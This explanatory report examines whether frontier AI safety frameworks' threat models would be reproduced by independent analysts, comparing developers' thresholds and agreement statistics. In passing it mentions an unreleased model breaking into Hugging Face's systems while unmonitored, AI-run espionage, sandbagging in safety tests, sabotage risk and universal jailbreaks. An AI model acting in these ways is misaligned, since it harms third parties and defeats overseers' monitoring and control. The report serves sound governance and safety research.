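# How reproducible are the threat models behind frontier AI safety frameworks?

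## Threat models in frontier AI safety frameworks and how agreement between them is measured

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's policy for identifying, measuring and limiting the most severe risks from its highly capable AI models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They began as voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework that describes how its practices correspond to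 both.

Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds: if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer adds stronger safeguards or halts. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes a later threshold for deciding whether the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to deploy or train further.

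Developers derive these levels from threat models. A threat model describes who or what could cause a given harm with an AI system, by which steps, how likely that is and how bad it would be. The practice comes from cybersecurity and national security, where analysts have long tried to work through possible attacks in advance. If a threshold depends on a threat model, it matters whether a second competent analyst, given the same information, would have produced the same threat model.

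### From threat model to safeguard

A criminal group that uses an AI model for ransomware attacks, in which it locks small firms' files and demands payment, can illustrate every step of the chain. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case in unusual detail. The group in the paper has about ten members, and its victims have 75 to 250 employees.

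The chain starts with a scenario list, which fixes the harms and actors that the analyst considers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, combines types of attacker, target and attack into 560 possible scenarios. The cyber study modelled nine. To narrow the list, the team favoured attacks with a historical record, dropped unrealistic pairings and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. These rules are sensible, but they all require judgment, and the last requires the analyst to guess where AI matters before building the model meant to show this.

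Ransomware against small firms could easily fall off another analyst's list. Frameworks aim at catastrophes, which the Frontier Model Forum puts at tens of billions of dollars in economic terms, and one attack in this scenario costs under a million. The scenario belongs in a framework only if the analyst adds up many small attacks. Whether to count uplift that way is unsettled, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges. (Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using the AI system.)

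The pathway is the ordered series of steps from access to the AI system to the harm. Murray and colleagues took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into fourteen categories. For the ransomware case they kept eleven and left out three, either because an attacker could do without them or because another step already covered them. Murray and colleagues point out in the method paper that narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match to a test of the AI model. But experts who estimate narrow steps may each picture a different mechanism, and their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

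The analyst estimates each step's chance of success. Two of the eleven steps were near certain, and the other nine had chances between 50% and 90%. The attack fails if any step fails, so the chances are multiplied, which gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. An analyst who rated each of the nine uncertain steps a tenth lower (45% instead of 50%, for example) would get 2.5%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also uses networks of linked probabilities as a basis for thresholds, so this sensitivity is not limited to one team's work.

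The other numbers are softer. To estimate how many such groups exist, Murray and colleagues began with about 700 criminal affiliates worldwide and applied one rough share after another, for size of group, size of victim and style of attack, until about ten were left. Their own low and high assumptions gave one and forty. For the number of attacks each group attempts in a year they tried three methods:

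- Working hours gave 150. The arithmetic had pointed to six attempts a week, but the team halved that because six seemed implausible for a group of ten to manage.
- Past successes per criminal, divided by the chance of success, gave 350.
- The income a group would need to keep its members motivated gave 400.

They settled on 200, leaning towards the first figure. So one team produced three answers to the same question from one set of sources, and the highest was 2.7 times the lowest.

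Multiplying the most likely values shows how these choices affect the estimate. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year, with a 6.4% success rate, carry out 128 successful attacks. At an average loss of $815,000 per attack (ransom plus recovery), the annual total is about $104 million. With one group it is $10 million, and with forty it is $417 million. These figures don't include any effect of AI. Murray and colleagues run simulations over whole ranges of values instead of multiplying single ones, and they advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

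The capability threshold turns such an account into a line that a model may cross. In the cyber domain, the Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds centre on two abilities: significantly helping people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and running attacks from start to finish without human help. The ransomware group fits the first badly, because its members are already skilled. An analyst thinking of novices may conclude that the scenario never triggers the threshold, while one worried about automation will see that the group could make many more attempts. Even where two analysts agree on the ability, words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" don't specify how much help is needed, and the Forum concedes that this subjectivity makes it hard to compare developers.

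They also have to agree on what baseline to measure the AI's help against. In an invented example, the group succeeds in 6% of attacks without AI, 9% with AI models already on the market and 10% with the new one. The uplift is four percentage points against a fixed baseline from before such models existed, but only one point against the tools available today. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers use both kinds of baseline and that both have problems. A fixed baseline can penalise a careful developer when others are less strict, while a moving one allows risk to grow through a series of small increases, none of which exceeds the threshold.

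Evaluators then test whether the model has the ability in question. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three approaches. Developers can compare a new model with an older one that they judged safe, test for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, or have people act out a large part of the scenario with and without the model. A bottleneck test is only as good as the pathway it is based on. If one analyst thinks the hard part of a ransomware attack is getting into the network and another thinks it is spreading once inside, they will commission different tests and may get different answers about the same AI model. Some steps have no good test. For example, Murray and colleagues had to tie every parameter to one of two technical benchmarks, neither of which measures the ability to manipulate people.

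The last element is the safeguard, such as tighter access, monitoring, or a delayed release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company cannot deploy a model at the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model at "Critical" must also meet requirements during development. OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still under development. OpenAI tightened security controls, extended monitoring to training and evaluation, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It based its conclusion on both preliminary test results and expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a lower bar than "has shown", so a team that required positive proof could have read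 the same results and waited to add safeguards.

Analysts can therefore disagree at any stage, but an early disagreement matters more because it affects every later stage. Two analysts who disagree only about safeguards still share the scenario, pathway and test results, so they can debate the safeguards. But if one analyst never listed small firms, the two have no shared pathway to estimate, test to run or safeguard to debate for that scenario.

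### Reproducibility, repeatability and validity

Reproducibility is the degree to which different analysts, working independently from the same information, reach the same result. *AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model for AI agents, compared panels of judges who rated agent software and concluded that their agreement supports reproducibility only when the evidence shown to them is fixed. Agreement is harder to reach when analysts gather their own evidence, which is closer to what happens when two companies each write a threat model.

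Repeatability is the degree to which the same analyst reaches the same result when repeating an analysis later. An analyst can be perfectly repeatable and still disagree with everyone else, for example by being consistently stricter.

A threat model is valid if it is right about the world, and agreement between analysts does not guarantee that. In the ransomware study, for example, one of the main sources for ransom payments and recovery costs is a survey by the security company Sophos, which asked firms about their most significant ransomware attack. Murray and colleagues note that this may push the figures up, and the survey's average ransom across firms of all sizes was about four times that of another source, Coveware. If two analysts both use the survey figure as the cost of a typical attack, their estimates will match but will be too high.

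Agreement within a panel can mislead in the same way. The study also used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. These simulated experts agreed with each other more closely than nine human experts did, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. The two panels cannot both be right, and the simulated panel's closer agreement is no reason to believe it. The human panel could be wrong too, since, as Murray and colleagues put it, "all experts might be far from the true value".

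Checking validity directly would require a record of actual harms from AI systems, and that record is thin. As a partial substitute, Murray and colleagues in the method paper asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probability estimates. They had deliberately falsified three of the estimates, along with the reasoning, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that expert review can catch gross errors, but the test involved one reviewer and provides little evidence about subtle errors. Reproducibility is easier to test, and it limits validity, because if two analysts give very different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong.

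### Four measures of agreement

Different parts of a threat model need different measures of agreement, because lists of threats, severity categories, scores and probabilities are different kinds of data.

The usual measure of agreement between scenario lists is overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, which is the number of threats that both analysts found divided by the number that at least one found. Suppose analyst A lists ransomware against small firms, ransomware against large firms, payment fraud, theft of customer data and sabotage of a power plant. Analyst B lists ransomware, payment fraud, theft of customer data and attacks that flood a website with traffic. Two of the seven distinct entries match exactly, so the overlap is 2/7, or 0.29. Merging A's two ransomware entries into one raises the overlap to 3/5, or 0.60, even though neither analyst has changed their mind about the threats.

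Murray and colleagues did split ransomware by firm size, to see whether AI lets attackers move up to better-defended victims. An analyst not interested in that question would have no reason to make the split. Any overlap figure therefore depends on who matched the entries and how generously. Unequal list lengths also lower the overlap. If A lists twenty threats and B lists only five of the same ones, the overlap is 0.25 even though A found everything B did. Overlap also weights all threats equally, so missing a catastrophic threat lowers the figure as much as missing a minor one.

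Kappa measures how well two analysts agree when they sort threats into categories such as "severe" and "not severe", correcting for the agreement they would reach by sorting at random. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives worked examples for two invented cases of twenty threats each.

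| | Both say severe | Only A says severe | Only B says severe | Neither says severe | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed list | 7 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Mostly severe list | 16 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

The analysts agree on sixteen of the twenty threats in both lists, but kappa is 0.6 for the mixed list and about −0.11 for the other because it adjusts for the agreement expected by chance. In the mixed list, A calls 50% of the threats severe and B calls 40% severe, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 50%. In the other list, both call 90% severe, so chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

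*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) shows the same pattern in real data. In its repeatability test, the same 57 medical interactions were scored twice. The two rounds gave the same risk level 88% of the time, but kappa was 0.16. Another score in the same test had slightly lower agreement, 84%, but a kappa of 0.79. This is a particular problem for frontier AI, where threats are listed because somebody already thought them severe. A low kappa may mean that the analysts disagree, or only that they put nearly everything in the top category, and readers need to see the raw agreement as well to tell which.

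With more than two ordered categories, analysts usually weight disagreements by size, so that "low" against "critical" counts for more than "high" against "critical". The choice of weights can change the measured agreement considerably. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 instances of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and were within one level in 96.7%. Kappa was 0.58 with linear weights, which count a two-level gap as twice as bad as a one-level gap, and 0.73 with quadratic weights, which count it as four times as bad.

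The intraclass correlation measures agreement between numerical scores. It is the share of variation in ratings that comes from the things rated rather than from the raters. Suppose analyst A scores three threats 2, 5 and 8 out of ten, and analyst B scores each two points higher, at 4, 7 and 10. The threats' average scores are 3, 6 and 9, which have a variance (the standard measure of spread) of 9. The analysts' own averages are 5 and 7, which have a variance of 2. Nothing else varies, so the intraclass correlation is 9/(9 + 2), or 0.82.

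Suppose the threats are more alike, so that A gives 5, 6 and 7, and B gives 7, 8 and 9. The gap between the analysts is still two points, but the variance between threats is now 1, and the intraclass correlation drops to 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports this effect for two AI raters of discussion messages. On some dimensions they often gave identical scores, but the intraclass correlation was still low because most messages got the same score. Intraclass correlations from different studies are therefore comparable only if the things rated were about equally varied.

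In both invented cases, the analysts rank the threats identically and differ only in how severely they score them. One version of the intraclass correlation excludes such consistent differences and would equal 1.0 in both cases. That version overstates agreement for a threshold decision, because a consistently harsher analyst will put more models over the threshold. Such differences occur in practice. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), a study of chatbot behaviour, one of the four raters gave higher scores on the main outcome than the other three. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 for pairs that included this rater and 0.91 to 0.95 for the rest.

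A published agreement figure can describe either one rater or the average of several, and the difference can be large. In that same study, the intraclass correlation for the certainty of the chatbot's language was 0.33 for a single rater and 0.66 for the average of all four. A company that uses one team's threat model is relying on the equivalent of a single rater. Single-rater agreement can be even lower. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), where three experts rated AI responses on mental health, it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation reflected real differences between responses. The rest was measurement error and systematic disagreement, which arose because the experts worked from different clinical principles. More ratings from the same people would have measured that disagreement more precisely without reducing it.

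For probyability estimates, the ratio of the highest to the lowest is a better measure of agreement than the average gap in percentage points, which hides large relative differences between small probabilities. Estimates of 1% and 2% are one point apart, as are 50% and 51%, but in the first pair one analyst expects twice as many successful attacks as the other. If five analysts put the chance of a successful attack at 2%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 40%, the ratio is 20.

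The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest is a crude measure of agreement. It depends on only two analysts' answers, and here the middle three analysts are within a factor of two of each other. Adding analysts can only raise the ratio or leave it unchanged, so a panel of thirty will tend to look more divided than a panel of five. If anyone answers zero, the ratio is undefined. It can also hide large differences between high probabilities. If two analysts put the chance that a defence fails at 50% and 99%, their estimates differ by a factor of about two, but the chances that it holds, 50% and 1%, differ by a factor of fifty.

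The ratio between two analysts' estimates for one step is a poor guide to the ratio for the whole pathway. If one analyst gives 60% and the other 40% for each of nine steps, their estimates differ by a factor of 1.5 on each step but by a factor of about 38 for the whole attack. Much of the difference cancels if each analyst is the more pessimistic on about half the steps, so the overall gap depends heavily on whether they disagree at random or one is consistently more worried.

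## Comparing published frameworks and outside reviews of the same AI model

Developers' published frameworks look alike on biology, although each company has had to decide who might misuse its models, what those people would do and how much help is too much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares six member companies and finds that they typically use "slight variations on the same core" threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources they could use.

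### Thresholds for biological weapons

The table compares the six thresholds. Anthropic's comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI's dates from April 2025. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still applying the old thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber ability. The other four are given as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in May 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

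| Developer | Wording from | Who gets help | What they could then do | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential | "significantly help" | Not stated |
| OpenAI (High) | April 2025 | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 |
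| Google DeepMind | May 2025 | An actor with few resources | Cause a mass casualty event | "significantly assist" | Not stated |
| Amazon | May 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon | "material uplift" | Publicly available research or tools |
| Microsoft (High) | May 2025 | Someone with medium skill, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | "meaningful uplift" | Not stated |
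| Meta | May 2025 | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows | "sufficient" capabilities | Research or tools available now |

The threat models are similar, but their differences could change the result of an evaluation. Google DeepMind describes an attacker with few resources, while the others describe attackers with little skill. The difference matters for a group with money but no scientists. In May 2025 Anthropic assumed attackers of this kind, with funding and up to a year but no initial expertise. An evaluator using that assumption would give test subjects months and a budget, while one using Google DeepMind's wording might give them neither and could find the same model less dangerous.

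Amazon requires that the attacker could produce the weapon "reliably". Suppose that 30% of biology graduates complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help and 10% complete it without. That threefold improvement sounds like meaningful assistance in OpenAI's sense, but a procedure with a 70% failure rate is hardly reliable.

Companies with several tiers also assign the same kind of attacker to different tiers. OpenAI reserves its Critical tier for a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the whole engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. Microsoft's Critical tier also covers a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor to make and deliver a known threat, a capability that on its own would reach only OpenAI's High tier. The difference matters because OpenAI's policy at Critical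 is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Even within one company, definitions of severe harm vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A biological attack that killed 200 people and injured few others would meet only the second definition. The lower threshold comes from laws and the higher one from OpenAI's own priorities. An analyst who started from the lower threshold would have many more scenarios to consider. Anthropic gives no figure for catastrophic risk in general and declines to adopt any statutory definition. It offers a benchmark only for novel weapons, which is events comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

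Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. The 2025 version, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, measured help to novices against the online resources of 2023, and its higher tier concerned "moderately resourced state programs". The current version gives no baseline for novices. Its higher tier concerns a well-funded team that could use the model in place of one of a few world-leading specialists, assuming the best AI models otherwise available were those of 2023. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the higher threshold in May 2026 to track the threat model of concern more closely. The revision may well be an improvement, but it means Anthropic described its most worrying biological attacker in two quite different ways within about a year.

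### Thresholds for cyberattacks

Developers agree less about cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues collected the thresholds from the frameworks in force in January 2026. The entries for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the Emirati company G42 and an older version of Anthropic's policy do not specify the attacker's skill. Amazon specifies a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. Microsoft's High tier concerns actors of low to medium skill. Magic, a small developer of coding models, has one condition that experts' costs fall at least tenfold and another that concerns a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power.

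The baselines vary just as much. Amazon compares the model's help with publicly available research and tools, and Meta compares the cost of an automated attack with the price of the same service on the black market. Google DeepMind's threshold is "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". An analyst needs a complete threat model to apply this threshold, because expected harm depends on the attackers, pathways and probabilities, which the wording doesn't specify.

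An analyst considering the ransomware group from the previous section, with ten skilled members who attack small firms, would need to test the same model differently under each of three frameworks. Under Google DeepMind's wording, the analyst would have to add up the extra damage that such groups could do. Under Amazon's, the analyst would test whether a moderately skilled person could discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, so the group itself would hardly matter. Under Magic's condition for experts, the analyst would ask whether the cost of finding such vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure had fallen tenfold.

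Jackson and colleagues conclude that industry thresholds are typically not grounded in specific threat models and are only weakly linked to evidence. They describe two incidents, both investigated by Anthropic, that show why it is hard to choose which attacker to model. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI system carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. The first case would probably lead an analyst to write a threshold about novices, and the second to write one about automation.

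### Which risks developers list

Comparing frameworks within one domain assumes that every developer lists that domain. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. It lists novel and non-novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If Anthropic's two weapons thresholds count as one entry and its automated research entry matches OpenAI's self-improvement entry, the companies share two of four distinct entries, an overlap of 0.5.

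This figure is a poor guide to how far the companies disagree, because it depends on which documents are counted and how risks are matched. Jackson and colleagues note that Anthropic has risk tiers for cyber offence in a separate compliance document. Counting those tiers raises the overlap to 0.75. The overlap between OpenAI's own two frameworks is just as sensitive to matching. Besides cyber offence and CBRN weapons, OpenAI's governance framework lists harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI discusses self-improvement under loss of control. If these count as the same risk, the two frameworks overlap by 0.75, and otherwise by 0.4.

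The rules for getting onto a list tell us more. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal pathway to severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The outcome is new, in the sense that nobody could achieve it as described with existing tools such as those of 2021.
- The harm is immediate once it happens, or nothing feasible could remedy it.

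The second criterion rules out dangers that nobody can yet test for, however bad they would be. OpenAI puts some of these in a separate research list, which includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in safety tests. There is a good argument for excluding them, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But an analyst who chose scenarios by severity before considering tests would end up with a different list.

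Developers also say little about how they would find a danger that nobody has listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

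Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. These figures predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the industry's best practice on every criterion would score 54%. That is 20 points above Anthropic's score because other companies did better on some criteria, so frameworks with similar thresholds can rest on quite different methods.

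Stelling and colleagues score whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. They acknowledge that scoring takes subjective judgment, and a team with other criteria could rank the companies differently. But they published a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 scores, so another team could check their work. Developers rarely make their own threat models as easy to check.

### How developers write and approve threat models

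OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews and approves the company's threat models. OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and commits to stating in each one how it chose which threat models to assess. Internal specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues comment on the draft, and trusted outsiders usually do too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision.

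So at both companies, people with authority examine a threat model that others wrote. Their review can catch mistakes, but it cannot show whether a second team would have written the same threat model. Anthropic's procedure does not call for a second draft by people who have not seen the first.

A single judgment about the pathway can change which security measures a framework requires. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded insiders from the attackers that its security standard at the time, ASL-3, had to withstand. It explained in its changelog that its main CBRN scenario involved large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the model's safeguards on almost any request) than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. An analyst who thought that one dishonest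 employee might sell the model to one determined group would have kept insiders in and required different security measures, even with the same threshold.

Wording can also fail when two readers interpret it differently. Early in 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research referred to AI squeezing two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic's record of changes, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. These are very different, because doubling the input to research need not double the output. Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its current policy, it gives the example that if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81.

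In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again, because people had asked whether it would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it would not, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company deserves credit for publishing these corrections. They are also direct evidence that careful readers had interpreted the same threshold differently, and that Anthropic needed two revisions in about three months to deal with the cases they raised.

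Developers could reduce such disagreement by specifying the tests in advance. In October 2024, however, Anthropic replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained in the changelog that predefined tests may miss new risks or may be stricter than the threshold warrants. This is a fair objection, because agreement on the result of an obsolete test is of little use. But Anthropic acknowledges that, with this flexibility, one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

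The drawback was visible in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed an earlier version of the research threshold. Anthropic concluded that it had not, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

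During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on that model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. No reader of OpenAI's framework could have foreseen that judgment. The error lay in applying the published thresholds, so the thresholds cannot show whether another team would have made a better estimate.

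### Why similar wording is weak evidence of reproducibility

The companies read one another's work and consult the same people, so the similarity of their biosafety thresholds is less impressive than it would be if six teams had written them without contact. OpenAI acknowledges in footnotes that Meta's framework informed its five criteria and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI's governance framework also draws on METR's original proposal for responsible scaling policies. The Frontier Model Forum based its account of the consensus on discussions among its members and with outside biosafety experts, then published it for everyone to use.

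Newer frameworks may be even more alike. METR (2025) has released a public-domain framework template with example language and blanks to fill in. METR based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice, but also on California's law and METR's own survey of existing policies, and does not present it as the state of the art. Companies that start from the template will produce similar documents even if their own analysts would have reached different conclusions.

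Copying makes agreement between companies weaker evidence. Suppose we want to know whether nearly all competent analysts would choose the novice as the main biological threat, or only half of them would. If six teams choose independently and all pick the novice, that result is 64 times as likely in the first case as in the second, because six coin tosses all come up heads only once in 64 tries. If one team chooses and the other five copy it, the result is only twice as likely. The companies fall between these extremes. They have their own experts, who would presumably object to a scenario they found absurd, so each company's acceptance of the novice scenario adds some evidence.

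Changes over time raise the same problem. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a threshold for stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further evaluation instead. Six months later OpenAI moved a similar ability from its tracked categories to its research list. The documents could fit any of several explanations. The two companies may have independently decided that the danger was less pressing than they had thought, OpenAI may have been persuaded by Anthropic's reasoning, or both may have listened to the same outside experts.

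The differences between frameworks are more informative than the similarities. Companies that have read each other's thresholds and discussed them in the same industry body still use different baselines and describe different attackers. Teams that had never been in contact would probably differ more. Some of the differences may come from legal advice or the date of a company's last revision rather than a considered disagreement about risk. The rest concern the elements that determine whether a particular model crosses a threshold.

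### Outside reviews of a developer's analysis

In an outside review, the reviewer and the developer consider the same model and much of the same evidence, which avoids one weakness of comparing frameworks. METR has published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic has since added rules for such reviews to its policy. The company gives outside reviewers a Risk Report within a week of sending it to its board, redacted only as needed to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. It asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic asks reviewers to judge whether the report contains enough information and how strong its reasoning is, explain any disagreement with its key claims, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

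The terms protect the reviewers' candour fairly well. Reviewing organisations and their reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the organisation's work should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

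Reviewers can be candid without analysing the risks independently. They start from the developer's scenarios, pathways and estimates, and Anthropic does not ask them to write their own threat model. If they agree with the report, readers cannot tell from the published agreement whether they would have reached the same conclusion unaided, would have started from other scenarios but were persuaded by the developer's, or found the argument reasonable without thinking it the only reasonable one.

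Reviewers can also more easily notice a bad number than a missing scenario. The expert who caught all three of the estimates that Murray and colleagues had falsified could examine those estimates and the reasons given for them. Reviewers have no similar prompt to think of an attacker the developer never considered. A review is therefore weakest at checking the list of scenarios, where disagreement matters most.

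In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Simon Mylius (2025) used a more systematic method to look for omissions in a threat model that other researchers had published. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, the analyst maps who or what controls each part of a system and asks how each control action could lead to harm. Mylius found causal factors that unstructured methods may miss. This suggests that a published threat model can be incomplete in ways that a second analysis will reveal. It is weaker evidence for STPA itself, since another careful reader might have found something new without it. Because Mylius started from the published scenario, the exercise could not show whether a fresh analyst would have chosen that scenario.

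Anthropic's rules also make it difficult to compare reviewers' judgments of the same section. The company may divide a Risk Report among reviewers according to their expertise, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes sense when few people understand both biological weapons and AI sabotage. But if only one reviewer reads the section on biological weapons, nobody can learn whether a second would have raised the same objections. The rules require a full review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

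Disagreement in a review is easier to interpret than agreement. If a reviewer reads the developer's full case and still disputes a claim, the evidence they share does not settle it. A developer could make agreement more informative by giving reviewers the model, the test results and a description of the planned release, and asking them to write down their own scenarios, pathways and estimates before reading its report.

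## Experiments in which security analysts study the same system

For about a decade, software security researchers have given several teams the same description of a system, asked each team for its own list of threats, and compared the results. The systems were drones, newspaper software, vehicles and medical devices rather than AI models, and many of the analysts were students. But unlike the companies that write frontier AI safety frameworks, the teams started from the same documents and worked separately.

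### How STRIDE works

Most of these experiments use STRIDE, a method that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat:

- Spoofing: pretending to be another user or program.
- Tampering: changing data or software without permission.
- Repudiation: being able to deny having done something.
- Information disclosure: getting hold of private information.
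- Denial of service: making the system unavailable to its users.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining access rights that one should not have.

The analyst starts by drawing a data flow diagram, a map of how information moves through the system. For an online newspaper, it might show a subscriber sending a password to a login program, which checks it against a database of accounts. The analyst then uses a table to find which kinds of threat apply to each element of the diagram. Subscribers are open to spoofing and repudiation, the login program to all six kinds of threat in the table, and the database and connections to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. For each match, a published catalogue lists concrete attacks, such as eavesdropping on a connection, and the analyst keeps those that could happen in the system.

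*Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* (Mead, 2021) describes STRIDE as "prone to different results based on implementer", even though two analysts with the same diagram will go through the same checks. STRIDE gives analysts far more guidance than a frontier AI developer gets when deciding which attackers to worry about.

### How much student teams find

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to software for publishing a digital newspaper. In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams, which spent an average of 25 hours on the task. Two of the researchers graded the reports against the catalogue, in which about 60 threats applied to the system. The teams found an average of 21 of these, with a range of eight to 53, and reported an average of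 five incorrect threats.

The teams could choose which part of the system to study, which might seem to explain the spread. But teams that had chosen the same part also got very different results:

| Part of the system | Correct threats found by each team |
|---|---|
| Journalists and managers | 8, 13, 16, 18 |
| Consumers and advertisers | 15, 38, 53 |
| Whole system | 13, 15, 22 |

Even if all 15 threats on the shortest list for consumers and advertisers were also on the list of 53, the overlap between the two lists would be only 0.28. Scandariato and colleagues found no link between the number of correct threats and either the size of a team's diagram or the hours it spent.

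These counts give only a rough estimate of how often two teams found the same threats. The average team found 36% of the applicable threats. If all threats were equally easy to find and the teams searched independently, two average teams would both find 13% of the threats and together find 59%, an overlap of 0.22 (13% divided by 59%). The true overlap is probably higher, because some threats are easier to spot and most teams will list those.

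The remaining 16 students, in four teams, analysed a version of the newspaper system that already had some security controls. They missed 69% of the threats, so the result did not depend on the system being unprotected. It might still depend on the analysts being students, although these students had more training in threat modelling than was usual at Microsoft.

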